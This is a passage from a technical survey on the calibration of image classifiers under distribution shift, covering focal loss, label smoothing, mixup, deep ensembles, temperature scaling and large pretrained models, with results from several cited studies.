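With cross-entropy, $g$ is always 1 and $\eta_k = p_k$. With focal loss, $\eta_k$ and $p_k$ generally differ. In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove that the minimiser of focal loss is underconfident whenever its confidence is between 0.5 and 1. It can be overconfident when there are many classes and its confidence is low. It still ranks the classes correctly, so its predictions are the most accurate possible.

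With two classes, focal loss distorts the true probabilities in nearly the same way as temperature scaling. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, prove bounds which imply that, for $\gamma = 2$, the probabilities that minimise the expected focal loss equal those from dividing the true logits by a number between 2.45 and 3.

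The table gives the best confidence under each loss.

| Loss | Ten classes, label certain | Two classes, true probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0.800 |
| Entropy regularisation, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.9996 | 0.778 |
| Label smoothing, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.955 | 0.785 |
| Both | 0.921 | 0.764 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 1 | 0.627 |

### Mixup

Mixup changes the inputs as well as the labels. It draws a number $\mu$ between 0 and 1 and blends two training examples:

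$$\tilde x = \mu x_i + (1-\mu)x_j, \qquad \tilde t = \mu t_i + (1-\mu)t_j$$

In mixup training, the loss on a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog is lowest when the model assigns cat a probability of 0.7 and dog 0.3, which requires a gap of only $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ between their logits. If the mixing weight $\mu$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the confidence that minimizes the loss on blends of different classes averages 0.75. The loss doesn't limit confidence on unblended photographs, so any reduction in confidence on them must carry over from training on the blends. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reports better calibration on images and better uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution data.

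### What the early studies found

The results in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) suggested that label smoothing could replace temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing lowered a ResNet's ECE from 0.150 to 0.024, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.021. On ImageNet, label smoothing lowered another network's ECE from 0.071 to 0.035, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.022. In a translation task, the two methods had almost the same ECE, but label smoothing had a worse NLL than ordinary training at every temperature tried.

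A year later, Mukhoti and colleagues compared several losses on 11 combinations of network and dataset. Their version of focal loss used $\gamma = 5$ when the network gave the true class a probability below 0.2, and $\gamma = 3$ otherwise. The table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling, with the fitted temperature in brackets. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and SST contains film reviews labelled positive or negative.

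| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 0.032 → 0.009 (2.2) | 0.043 → 0.018 (0.8) | 0.016 → 0.008 (0.9) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.175 → 0.034 (2.1) | 0.078 → 0.040 (1.1) | 0.045 → 0.020 (1.1) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.153 → 0.055 (1.4) | 0.152 → 0.065 (0.7) | 0.018 → 0.018 (1.0) |
| SST, Tree-LSTM | 0.074 → 0.026 (1.8) | 0.048 → 0.041 (1.2) | 0.092 → 0.018 (0.7) |

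Focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in 10 of the 11 cases before temperature scaling and in all 11 after it, although some of the differences after scaling were tiny. Label smoothing had a higher ECE than cross-entropy in all 11 cases after scaling. Several of the fitted temperatures were below 1, which means the loss had made the network underconfident. On Tiny-ImageNet, label smoothing replaced overconfidence with about the same amount of underconfidence.

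Charoenphakdee and colleagues attribute the success of focal loss to two errors cancelling out. Its minimiser is usually underconfident, while a network that overfits its training data is overconfident. Their results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. The best $\gamma$ was 0 for a ResNet with 8 layers, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110, and it rose to 3 when the 110-layer network was trained on only a tenth of the data. In further tests, focal loss gave worse calibration than cross-entropy on most of 30 datasets.

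A loss with an unbiased minimiser can also lower confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks to minimise the Brier score, which is lowest at the true probabilities. Before scaling, these networks had a lower ECE than those trained with cross-entropy in ten of the 11 cases. Like the gradient of focal loss, the gradient of the Brier score shrinks as the predicted probability of the true class approaches 1, so this shrinking probably explains part of the benefit of focal loss.

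All these figures are for in-distribution data. For shifted data, Mukhoti and colleagues measured only whether entropy separated shifted images from clean ones. They used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and added heavy noise to the test images. The table gives the percentage of random pairs in which the noisy image had higher entropy than the clean one, before temperature scaling.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Brier score | Focal loss |
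|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 78 | 72 | 84 | 85 |
| Wide-ResNet | 81 | 71 | 85 | 87 |

Focal loss did better than cross-entropy here and label smoothing did worse, but the comparison covered only one kind of noise and two architectures. The ranking also does not show whether confidence matched accuracy on the noisy images.

### Calibration on natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues measured calibration itself on their eight natural shifts for every loss in the table of best confidences, but not for mixup. When networks were trained from random weights and not calibrated post hoc, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On the animal and object photographs of Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither penalty alone was as consistent, and accuracy was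 similar for all the losses.

The advantage disappeared after post-hoc calibration. No loss then consistently beat cross-entropy, and for nearly all the post-hoc methods the differences between losses were not significant. Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that a developer who recalibrates the network does not need a special loss. Focal loss did keep a small lead after scaling in the 2020 results, but those came mostly from unshifted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 data.

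Among classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, those trained with the combined loss had the best uncorrected calibration under shift on six of the eight tasks. On three of those six, they were worse calibrated in-distribution.

### Recognising shift or lowering every confidence

As with outlier data, a loss could improve calibration under shift by helping the network recognise unfamiliar inputs, or just by lowering its confidence on every input, which would offset some of the overconfidence.

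Suppose a ten-class network is 95% accurate on the source and 80% accurate on the target, and gives every answer the confidence that minimises its loss. With cross-entropy, its confidence is close to 1, so it is overconfident by about 0.05 on the source and 0.20 on the target. With label smoothing and entropy regularisation, its confidence is 0.921, so it is underconfident by about 0.03 on the source and overconfident by about 0.12 on the target.

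Post-hoc calibration can distinguish the two explanations. Recalibrating on source data would bring both networks in the example to a confidence of 0.95, leaving both overconfident by 0.15 on the target. If the loss had instead helped the network recognise shifted inputs, the network would still be less confident on them than on source inputs after recalibration, and would keep some of its advantage. Roschewitz and colleagues found no consistent advantage, which favours the offset explanation. That explanation is also consistent with the poorer in-distribution calibration of some fine-tuned classifiers, and with the lack of a significant difference between the combined loss without correction and post-hoc methods that use outliers.

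The results on noisy CIFAR-10 images are some evidence that focal loss also helps a network detect corrupted images. If so, the effect was too small or too irregular to give focal loss a consistent advantage on the natural shifts.

An offset is useful only if its size suits the shift, and the developer has to choose it before training. Changing it later means retraining the network, whereas refitting a temperature takes seconds. Roschewitz and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ for every task, but the best setting can vary widely even without a shift. For focal loss, Mukhoti and colleagues recommend $\gamma = 3$ if $\gamma$ is fixed, while Komisarenko and Kull cite another study in which $\gamma = 10$ was best.

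### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Label smoothing can also make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found this effect consistently across a range of large tasks and architectures. They tested label smoothing on selective classification, in which a system rejects the answers it is least sure of.

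They trace the harm to the gradients on the logits. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing adds $\lambda(\mathbf{1}[k=y] - 1/K)$ to the gradient on logit $k$. If the network's answer is right with probability $a$, the average addition for the top logit is

$$\lambda\left(a - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so this term lowers the top logit, and lowers it more when the answer is more likely to be right. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.05$, the term is 0.043 for an answer that is 95% likely to be right and 0.020 for one that is 50% likely. A perfectly fitted network would keep its answers in the same order, because $(1-\lambda)\eta + \lambda/K$ rises with $\eta$. Real networks do not fit perfectly, and the term brings the logits of more and less likely answers closer together, so errors in the fit can more easily reverse their order.

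Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing pulls training images of the same class into a tight cluster, so the logits contain less information about which other classes an image resembles. They tested how this affects small networks trained to copy the outputs of larger ones on handwritten digits. The large network trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate than one trained with dropout (0.59% against 0.67%). But the small network that copied it had a higher error rate than the one that copied the dropout network (0.91% against 0.74%).

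The gain in calibration can outweigh the loss of separation between correct and incorrect answers. Before recalibration, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation had the lowest Brier score, which measures both, on six of the eight natural shifts. But recalibrating on source data removes most of the advantage in calibration, and temperature scaling does little to restore a lost ranking of correct above incorrect answers. Cross-entropy is therefore the safer choice for a developer who plans to recalibrate and to reject uncertain answers.

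## Why ensembles stay better calibrated, and by how much

A deep ensemble lowers confidence where its members disagree, and they tend to disagree more on shifted inputs. Softer training losses and outlier data, by contrast, seem to work mainly by lowering confidence on every input. On the corrupted ImageNet images of the 2019 benchmark, the median ECE of ensembles was about a third of a single network's. But averaging also lowers confidence on source data, so an ensemble of calibrated members can be underconfident there.

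### Averaging never raises confidence

Let $p_{mk}$ be the probability that member $m$ of an ensemble of $M$ networks gives to class $k$, and let $k^*$ be the class with the highest average probability. No member can give $k^*$ more than it gives its own top class, so

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_{mk^*}}_{\text{ensemble's confidence}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \max_k p_{mk}}_{\text{members' average confidence}}$$

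The two sides are equal only when $k^*$ is a top class for every member. Suppose three members of a two-class ensemble give class 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The third member predicts class 2 with confidence 0.8, so the members' average confidence is 0.87. The ensemble gives class 1 a probability of 0.67. The difference of 0.20 comes entirely from the third member, which gives class 1 a probability 0.6 lower than it gives class 2, and this gap is divided by three in the average.

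Averaging usually raises accuracy too, which also reduces overconfidence. Subtracting the members' average signed gap from the ensemble's, and rearranging, gives

$$\text{gap}_{\text{ens}} = \overline{\text{gap}} - (\text{acc}_{\text{ens}} - \overline{\text{acc}}) - (\overline{\text{conf}} - \text{conf}_{\text{ens}})$$

where a bar marks an average over members. The last bracket is never negative. If averaging also raises accuracy, both brackets push the gap down. This is useful when members are overconfident and harmful when they are calibrated or underconfident.

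With two classes, the effect of disagreement has an exact size. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measure confidence with a score that is equivalent to a weighted signed gap:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(2c-1)(c-a)\bigr]$$

Here $c$ is the confidence and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $G$ is zero for a calibrated classifier, and positive values indicate overconfidence. If $p$ is the probability of class 1 and $y$ is 1 when that class is true, the expression inside the brackets equals $2p^2 - p(1+2y) + y$. Averaging the members' probabilities leaves the terms that are linear in $p$ at their average value. Only the squared term changes, and it gives

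$$G_{\text{ens}} = \overline{G} - 2\,\mathbb{E}[V(x)]$$

where $V(x)$ is the variance of the members' probabilities for input $x$. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, $V$ is 0.11, so averaging lowers the score on such inputs by 0.22. By this measure, averaging brings an ensemble closer to calibration only if the members' overconfidence $\overline{G}$ is larger than the average variance.

### Why members disagree more on shifted inputs

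The members of a deep ensemble train on the same data but start from different random weights. Training pushes them all towards the same answers on source inputs, but they can reach those answers in different ways. Suppose an object's shape and its background both identify its class in the source photographs, and each member adds up the two cues with its own weights. After a shift, the background points to the wrong class:

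| Member | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Source margin | Target margin | Target probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.98 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |

On source photographs, the ensemble and each of its members have a confidence of 0.98. On the target, the members' average confidence is still 0.91, but the ensemble's is 0.66. Applying a single temperature to any one member's source margins could not have produced this pattern, because the ensemble's confidence fell only after the cues separated.

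This correction does not work for errors that all members share. If all three members had member C's weights, each would predict the wrong class with confidence 0.88, and so would the ensemble. Members with the same architecture and training data are likely to share some errors. Sharing an encoder makes this worse, as in the earlier test on cloudy satellite images, because any information the encoder discards is missing for every member.

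Disagreement among ensemble members may also grow too slowly to keep the ensemble calibrated under shift. Rahaman and Thiery trained ensembles on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and sorted the test images by their distance from the training set, using features learned without labels. The ensembles' entropy rose with distance, but their confidence still rose relative to their accuracy. Averaging therefore doesn't guarantee calibration on an unknown distribution, and the impossibility results for single networks also apply to ensembles.

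### How many members are enough

If members are trained independently by the same procedure, the expected variance among $M$ of them is $1 - 1/M$ times the variance among infinitely many. Two members give half of the possible effect on $G$, five give 80% and ten give 90%.

Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that five gave most of the benefit. Under increasing blur, the Brier score on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet improved only slowly as ensembles grew beyond five.

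Rahaman and Thiery saw the same diminishing effect in a case where averaging did harm. They trained networks with mixup on a small part of CIFAR-10, which made the networks underconfident:

| Members | ECE of the average | ECE after scaling the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.073 | not reported |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| 8 | 0.134 | 0.030 |
| 15 | 0.139 | 0.032 |

Four members produced 77% of the increase that 15 members produced, close to the 80% the formula implies. The match is only suggestive, because ECE and $G$ are different quantities and accuracy also changed.

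### Could one larger network do the same?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one of them, so its advantage might come from its size. Abe and colleagues argued in 2022 that a larger single model can match an ensemble. If they are right, a developer could use the same computation for one bigger network instead of averaging several.

Ovadia and colleagues had tested a version of this idea on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters in the plain network and in the one with dropout. Under medium to high shift, the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights in most convolutional layers, so the wide network was nearly as large as the five-member ensembles that gave most of the benefit of ensembling.

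That control rules out the simplest explanation, that extra weights help however they are used, but it doesn't settle the objection. The wider networks were less accurate than the ensemble, so we can't tell from the test how well calibrated an equally accurate larger network would be. The test also covered only one increase in size for one small architecture. In a later comparison on natural shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues found that larger networks trained from random weights tended to be worse calibrated, which is further evidence that size alone doesn't explain the ensemble's better calibration.

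A single network need not, in principle, do worse than an ensemble. The average of ten networks' outputs is a function of the input, so a large enough network could compute it. The dispute is about what ordinary training produces. A fair test would compare an ensemble with single networks of the same accuracy on both source and shifted data, and report the computation each required.

### Why calibrated members make an underconfident ensemble

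Wu and Gales (2021) prove in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if an ensemble and all its members have a signed gap of zero on the same data, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its average member. This follows from the equation for the ensemble's gap, because with all the gaps at zero, any gain in accuracy would have to equal a gain in confidence, and averaging never raises confidence. If the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than their average, the ensemble is therefore underconfident.

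The proposition applies to top-label confidence, not to the average probability of each class. If every member's average probability for a class equals that class's frequency, the ensemble's does too, because the ensemble averages its members' probabilities. An ensemble can therefore predict the right share of dogs in a collection while being underconfident in its individual answers.

Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect with ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100, without mixup. They report the Brier score without dividing it by the number of classes.

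| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, unscaled | 0.708 | 0.098 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Average of unscaled networks | 0.784 | 0.059 | 0.78 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each scaled | 0.708 | 0.021 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of scaled networks | 0.784 | 0.132 | 0.86 | 0.331 |
| Average of unscaled networks, then scaled | 0.784 | 0.034 | 0.77 | 0.303 |

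Scaling each network before averaging more than doubled the ensemble's ECE. The scaled networks had an ECE of 0.021, so their average confidence can't have exceeded their average accuracy by more than that. Averaging raised accuracy by 0.076, so the ensemble must have been underconfident by at least 0.055, even without counting how much disagreement among the networks lowered its confidence.

Averaging the unscaled networks improved calibration because they were overconfident. Deep ensembles are usually tested this way, and Rahaman and Thiery suggest that this explains the common belief that averaging calibrates by itself. In this case, averaging went too far and left the ensemble underconfident, so its fitted temperature was below 1, as in all their experiments.

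An underconfident ensemble can still be a better predictor than its individual members. The average of scaled networks had a much higher ECE than the individual scaled networks, but a lower NLL and Brier score because it was more accurate. A developer who chose between them by ECE alone would reject the ensemble.

Whether a temperature is chosen to calibrate the members or their average matters more than whether it is applied before or after averaging. Rahaman and Thiery also applied one shared temperature to all the members before averaging, but chose it to minimise the NLL of the average. This left the members slightly overconfident and the ensemble nearly calibrated, and it worked about as well as scaling after averaging. Wu and Gales compared temperatures for the members with one for the average on CIFAR-100, apparently choosing both to minimise the ensemble's ECE. Across four architectures,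 the ensemble's ECE was 0.016 to 0.032 with member temperatures and 0.016 to 0.022 with one temperature for the average.

### Scaling before or after averaging under shift

These results favour calibrating the average, but they come from source data. Averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident, which can offset some of the overconfidence that a shift causes.

Take the earlier two-class network, which source scaling left with a confidence of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.70 on the target. Suppose an ensemble of such networks, each scaled, has a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.92 on the source, and a confidence of 0.76 and an accuracy of 0.73 on the target. Calibrating the average on source data means raising its confidence there from 0.88 to 0.92. If all inputs from the same distribution have the same confidence, this takes a further temperature of 0.82, which also raises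 confidence on the target:

| Correction | Source gap | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scale each member, then average | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Also scale the average on source data | 0 | +0.07 |

Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on their natural shifts. They built each ensemble from three randomly chosen classifiers they had already trained, then applied temperature scaling either to each member or to the average. Scaling members first gave lower ECE on shifted data throughout. Scaling the average gave lower ECE in-distribution on five of the eight tasks: Living17, Entity30, mammograms, eye images and chest X-rays. The trade-off also appeared with the energy-based method and with networks trained with label smoothing and entropy regularisation.

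In the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members with every calibration strategy, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models did best overall. The study recommends scaling the members before averaging them if shift is the main concern. But the advantage of this order depends on two errors offsetting each other, so it could leave an ensemble underconfident if the new data resemble the source.

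Applying a temperature below 1 to an ensemble's averaged prediction can still help after a shift if the average remains underconfident. This probably explains the earlier result for ResNet ensembles on corrupted ImageNet images.

Adding unrelated outlier data to the calibration set often made ensembles less well calibrated, although it helped single networks. Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding texture photographs raised ensembles' ECE on shifted eye images, mammograms and tissue slides, and raised it even more on in-distribution images. It made no difference whether they calibrated before or after averaging the members' predictions. The likely reason is that calibrating with outliers and averaging members that disagree both lower confidence, and together they lower it too far.

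Combining label smoothing and entropy regularisation in the training loss helped more when no post-hoc calibration followed. On all eight tasks, ensembles trained with this combined loss had lower ECE and Brier scores under shift than ensembles trained with cross-entropy. On in-distribution data, their ECE was often higher, including on both collections of everyday objects and animals, the mammograms, the chest X-rays and DomainNet.

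### Ensembles trained with mixup

Mixup creates a similar problem during training because it lowers each network's confidence, and averaging then lowers it further. Rahaman and Thiery found this even when averaging variants of a single network, produced with dropout or SWAG. SWAG draws weights from a distribution fitted to the later steps of training. When they trained with mixup on the full training set, averaging raised ECE for both methods on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For dropout on CIFAR-100, ECE rose from 0.049 to 0.091.

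Averaging can also worsen calibration under shift. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with strong mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with added noise:

| Prediction on noisy images | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 0.594 | 0.066 | 0.549 |
| Average | 0.646 | 0.151 | 0.511 |
| Average, then scaled | 0.646 | 0.017 | 0.480 |

This is an exception to the finding that ensembles are better calibrated under shift. The noise lowered the single networks' accuracy by only about seven percentage points, so the underconfidence from mixup and averaging probably outweighed the effect of the shift. Scaling the average helped on both clean and noisy images. The experiment did not include scaling the members first, so it doesn't directly contradict the results on natural shifts.

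Wen and colleagues (2021) also studied combining ensembles with data augmentation, and Rahaman and Thiery describe Wen and colleagues' method, CAMixup, as a promising solution. Without such a correction, a developer who combines mixup with an ensemble should check on held-out data whether the averaged prediction is overconfident or underconfident before assuming that its confidence should be lowered.

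### Averaging a standard model with a robust one

Calibrating members first can also make an ensemble more accurate, if the members are trained by different methods. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) averaged a model from ordinary training with one from a method meant to make it robust, such as removing misleading features or training only the top layer of a pretrained network. The robust model was usually less accurate on source data and more accurate on shifted data.

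Each model in the ensemble had its own temperature, chosen so that its average confidence equaled its accuracy on source data. The ensemble then averaged the models' probabilities. The table gives average accuracy over 11 natural shifts, including new countries, new camera locations and drawings instead of photographs.

| Model | Source accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
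| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Average of the two, each scaled | 90.3% | 74.5% |

Scaling matters because the more confident model has more influence on the average. If the standard model gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 and the robust model gives it 0.20, the average is 0.60 and the ensemble chooses class 1. If scaling lowers the standard model's 0.99 to 0.70, the average is 0.45 and the ensemble chooses class 2. Across the study's 14 datasets, scaling raised accuracy on shifted data from 73.1% to 74.7%. Weighting the models by their accuracy on source data gave only 72.1%, presumably because this gives the standard model more weight.

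On three of the 14 datasets, the ensemble's accuracy fell between those of its two members. These datasets are designed so that a misleading cue reverses under shift. In Waterbirds, for instance, most training pictures of water birds have water behind them, while the shifted pictures show them on land. Kumar and colleagues had predicted the in-between accuracy from a simplified model in which the two members use independent cues. When the cue reverses, the standard model favors the wrong class instead of only weakly favoring the right one.

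On a subset of the datasets, a pair of scaled robust models was nearly as accurate under shift as the mixed pair, averaging 76.2% against 76.5%. The mixed pair had a clearer advantage on source data, at 91.8% against 89.7%.

These results concern accuracy more than calibration. After source scaling, the standard and robust models still had average ECEs of 0.113 and 0.068 on shifted data, and the study gives no ECE for the ensemble. The robust model also wasn't always more confident where it was more accurate. On satellite data from Africa, it was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the standard model but 6 points less confident. Averaging the two models still gave slightly higher accuracy on that data than either model alone.

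### Dropout and Bayesian averaging

An ensemble can be seen as a rough form of Bayesian averaging, which averages predictions over every possible setting of a network's weights. Each setting counts in proportion to its probability given the training data and a prior, which is an assumption about the weights made before seeing any data. The exact average is infeasible to compute for large networks, so dropout and stochastic variational inference (SVI) average predictions over samples from simpler distributions. The averaging inequality applies to all of these methods.

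The effect of disagreement between samples on calibration depends on which layers vary. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Ovadia and colleagues measured a median ECE of 0.136 with last-layer dropout and 0.135 with last-layer SVI, both slightly worse than the plain network's 0.127. Dropout throughout the network reached 0.034. All samples from a last-layer method use the same features, so they share the same errors in them. On ImageNet, however, last-layer dropout did lower the median ECE, from 0.102 to 0.071.

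Deep ensembles were the most reliable of the methods in that benchmark, although SVI did better on shifted digits. On the advertising data, though, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once Ovadia and colleagues had randomised more than 60% of the categorical values. The ensemble's probabilities became worse at separating clicks from non-clicks as the shift grew. Roschewitz and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Seligmann and colleagues in which ensembling was also more effective under shift than any single Bayesian method.

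Izmailov and colleagues reported in 2021 that accurate Bayesian inference can itself fail under covariate shift, so poor approximation of Bayesian averaging may not be the only reason these methods fall short. For example, suppose a linear classifier is trained on images in which certain edge pixels are always black, with value zero. The weights on those pixels never affect the training loss, so if the priors on the weights are independent, the posterior for those weights is the same as their prior.

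If a new scanner adds noise at the edges, each sampled set of weights adds a different random amount to the margin. With an original margin of 4 and random contributions that have a standard deviation of 4, the average probability falls from 0.98 to about 0.82, even if the noise is unrelated to the class. The predicted class stays the same in this linear case, but in a deeper network the random contributions pass through later layers and can change the prediction too.

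Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks unused weights towards zero, so the members of a deep ensemble would mostly ignore the noisy edge. More disagreement therefore improves calibration only if it occurs where the answers become less accurate, and a prior chosen for convenience does not guarantee that.

### What the averaging costs

An ensemble of $M$ networks takes about $M$ times the computation and storage of one, in training and in use. Five networks give most of the benefit with half the computation and storage of the ten used in the main 2019 results. Kumar and colleagues needed two models, and the ensembles tested on natural shifts had three. Temperature scaling adds almost no computation.

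Dropout trains and stores only one network, but it needs a separate pass for every sample. Ovadia and colleagues averaged 128 passes per image on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so their dropout predictions took more computation than those of the ten-member ensemble. They found little improvement in dropout's Brier score beyond five samples, so a developer could use far fewer. Last-layer methods need even less computation because they run most of the network only once, but their members therefore share features on which they would otherwise disagree.

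## Large-scale pretraining and model architecture

Ensembles stay better calibrated under shift, but they require several networks. A developer can also look for a single network that is better calibrated under shift than those in the 2019 benchmark. Developers pretrain many newer image classifiers on a large, general collection of images, then fine-tune them by continuing the training on labelled examples of the task. Many newer classifiers also replace the convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, with a different architecture. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and computes how much each patch should influence every other. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but combines them with fully connected layers.

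Several studies report lower ECE on shifted images for large-scale pretrained models. The confidence of these models may follow accuracy more closely as the images change. The lower ECE could also come from higher accuracy, or from underconfidence on unshifted images that the shift happens to cancel.

### 180 image classifiers in 2021

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 classifiers from 16 families. A family is one design in several sizes, such as BiT, a group of pretrained ResNets. They measured ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on ImageNet-C and on three natural shifts, both for the raw probabilities and after fitting a temperature on 10,000 ordinary photographs.

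ECE generally rose with corruption severity, as it had in 2019, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. The scaled result is more informative because scaling on source data removes most of the difference in how overconfident or underconfident the networks initially were.

On ordinary photographs, the larger models in a family were usually more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. For example, one ViT had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010, while a larger one had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017. On heavily corrupted photographs, the larger models in most families were better calibrated, especially after scaling.

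In Minderer and colleagues' tests, models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet tended to remain unbeaten on the natural shifts ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. In the tests on cloudy satellite images, by contrast, an encoder's ECE on clean images barely predicted its rank under cloud. The results may differ because Minderer and colleagues ranked models by accuracy as well as ECE, and their models ranged from AlexNet (2012) to the best of 2021. Differences between such varied models are more likely to survive a shift.

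### How much of the improvement is accuracy

If a classifier is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 1, so

$$\text{ECE} = \overline{\text{conf}} - \text{acc} \;\le\; 1 - \text{acc}$$

If a classifier is overconfident at every confidence level, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so it can't exceed the error rate. Suppose that after a shift one such network has an accuracy of 0.60 and an average confidence of 0.80, while another has an accuracy of 0.80 and an average confidence of 0.90. The second network's ECE is 0.10 instead of 0.20, but both networks have half the largest ECE possible at their accuracy.

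This complicates the results of *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023). The study fine-tuned 100 pretrained models, with 3 million to 600 million parameters, and tested them on natural shifts such as new picture styles and tissue slides from another hospital. Larger models generally had lower ECE on the shifted data, except among MLP-Mixers and VGGs (an older convolutional design). Models pretrained on more images also had lower ECE. But accuracy improved too. On the shifted images of Office-Home, a ResNet-50 was right 62.7% of the time and a large ViT 87.4%. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, the largest possible average overconfidence fell from 0.373 to 0.126, regardless of how well confidence tracked accuracy.

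Because even random guessing can have a low ECE, Naganuma and colleagues advise comparing ECE mainly among accurate models.

Minderer and colleagues separated calibration from accuracy by comparing model families at the same error rate. On ImageNet, ViT was better calibrated than BiT at any given error rate. SimCLR, a family of ResNets pretrained without labels, tended to be worse calibrated than ResNets pretrained with labels. The researchers also fitted a straight line to predict each model's Brier score from its error rate and compared how far models fell above or below it. The families differed in much the same way as before, so accuracy does not explain all the differences between them.

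Accuracy may matter more than these differences in calibration when a developer chooses a model. Minderer and colleagues calculated costs for a system that either acts on the classifier's answer or refers the case to a person for a fixed fee. They compared a large BiT model with a small one whose error rate was 0.08 higher but whose ECE was 0.009 lower. The large model cost less at every fee they tried, as long as the system referred no more than about 70% of cases.

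### Underconfidence that a shift cancels

In the 2021 comparison, the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family seemed to become better calibrated as corruption got worse, because it was underconfident on ordinary photographs and corruption raised its confidence relative to its accuracy. After temperature scaling on ordinary photographs, its ECE rose with severity, like that of the other families.

Minderer and colleagues suspected label smoothing, because EfficientNet was the only family in their study trained with it. To test this, they trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of smoothing. Without scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, but the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After scaling on source data, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. ResNets behaved similarly. Like the results on natural shifts, this suggests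 that softer losses mainly lower confidence on every prediction.

*Beyond Overconfidence* found the same pattern in newer models in 2025. It compared six ImageNet classifiers:

| Model | Design | Pretraining before ImageNet | ECE on ImageNet-V2, compared with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | None | Higher |
| Swin | Transformer | None | Higher |
| ViT | Transformer | ImageNet-21k | Higher |
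| BEiT | Transformer | ImageNet-22k, by predicting hidden parts of images | Lower |
| EVA | Transformer | ImageNet-22k, by predicting hidden parts of images | Lower |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | ImageNet-22k | Lower |

BEiT, EVA and ConvNeXt were underconfident on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-V2, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the three older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. If a shift raises confidence relative to accuracy by 0.03, ECE falls by about 0.03 in a clearly underconfident network and rises by about the same amount in an overconfident one. Because the two ranges overlap in size, the raw figures give little sign that confidence followed accuracy more closely in the newer models.

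Temperature scaling fitted on source data removes this advantage. It lowered ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016 and still helped on ImageNet-V2, but it raised ECE on the much harder ImageNet-A. For EVA, it worsened calibration even on ImageNet-V2, as well as on the most heavily corrupted photographs.

*Beyond Overconfidence* recommends ConvNeXt because temperature scaling corrects its calibration error on in-distribution data and because the model is robust under shift. A developer can't get the full benefit of both, because scaling removes the initial underconfidence that accounts for at least part of the apparent robustness.

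Underconfidence probably doesn't explain the whole difference. After post-hoc calibration, the newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shifts. They were also more accurate on ImageNet, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

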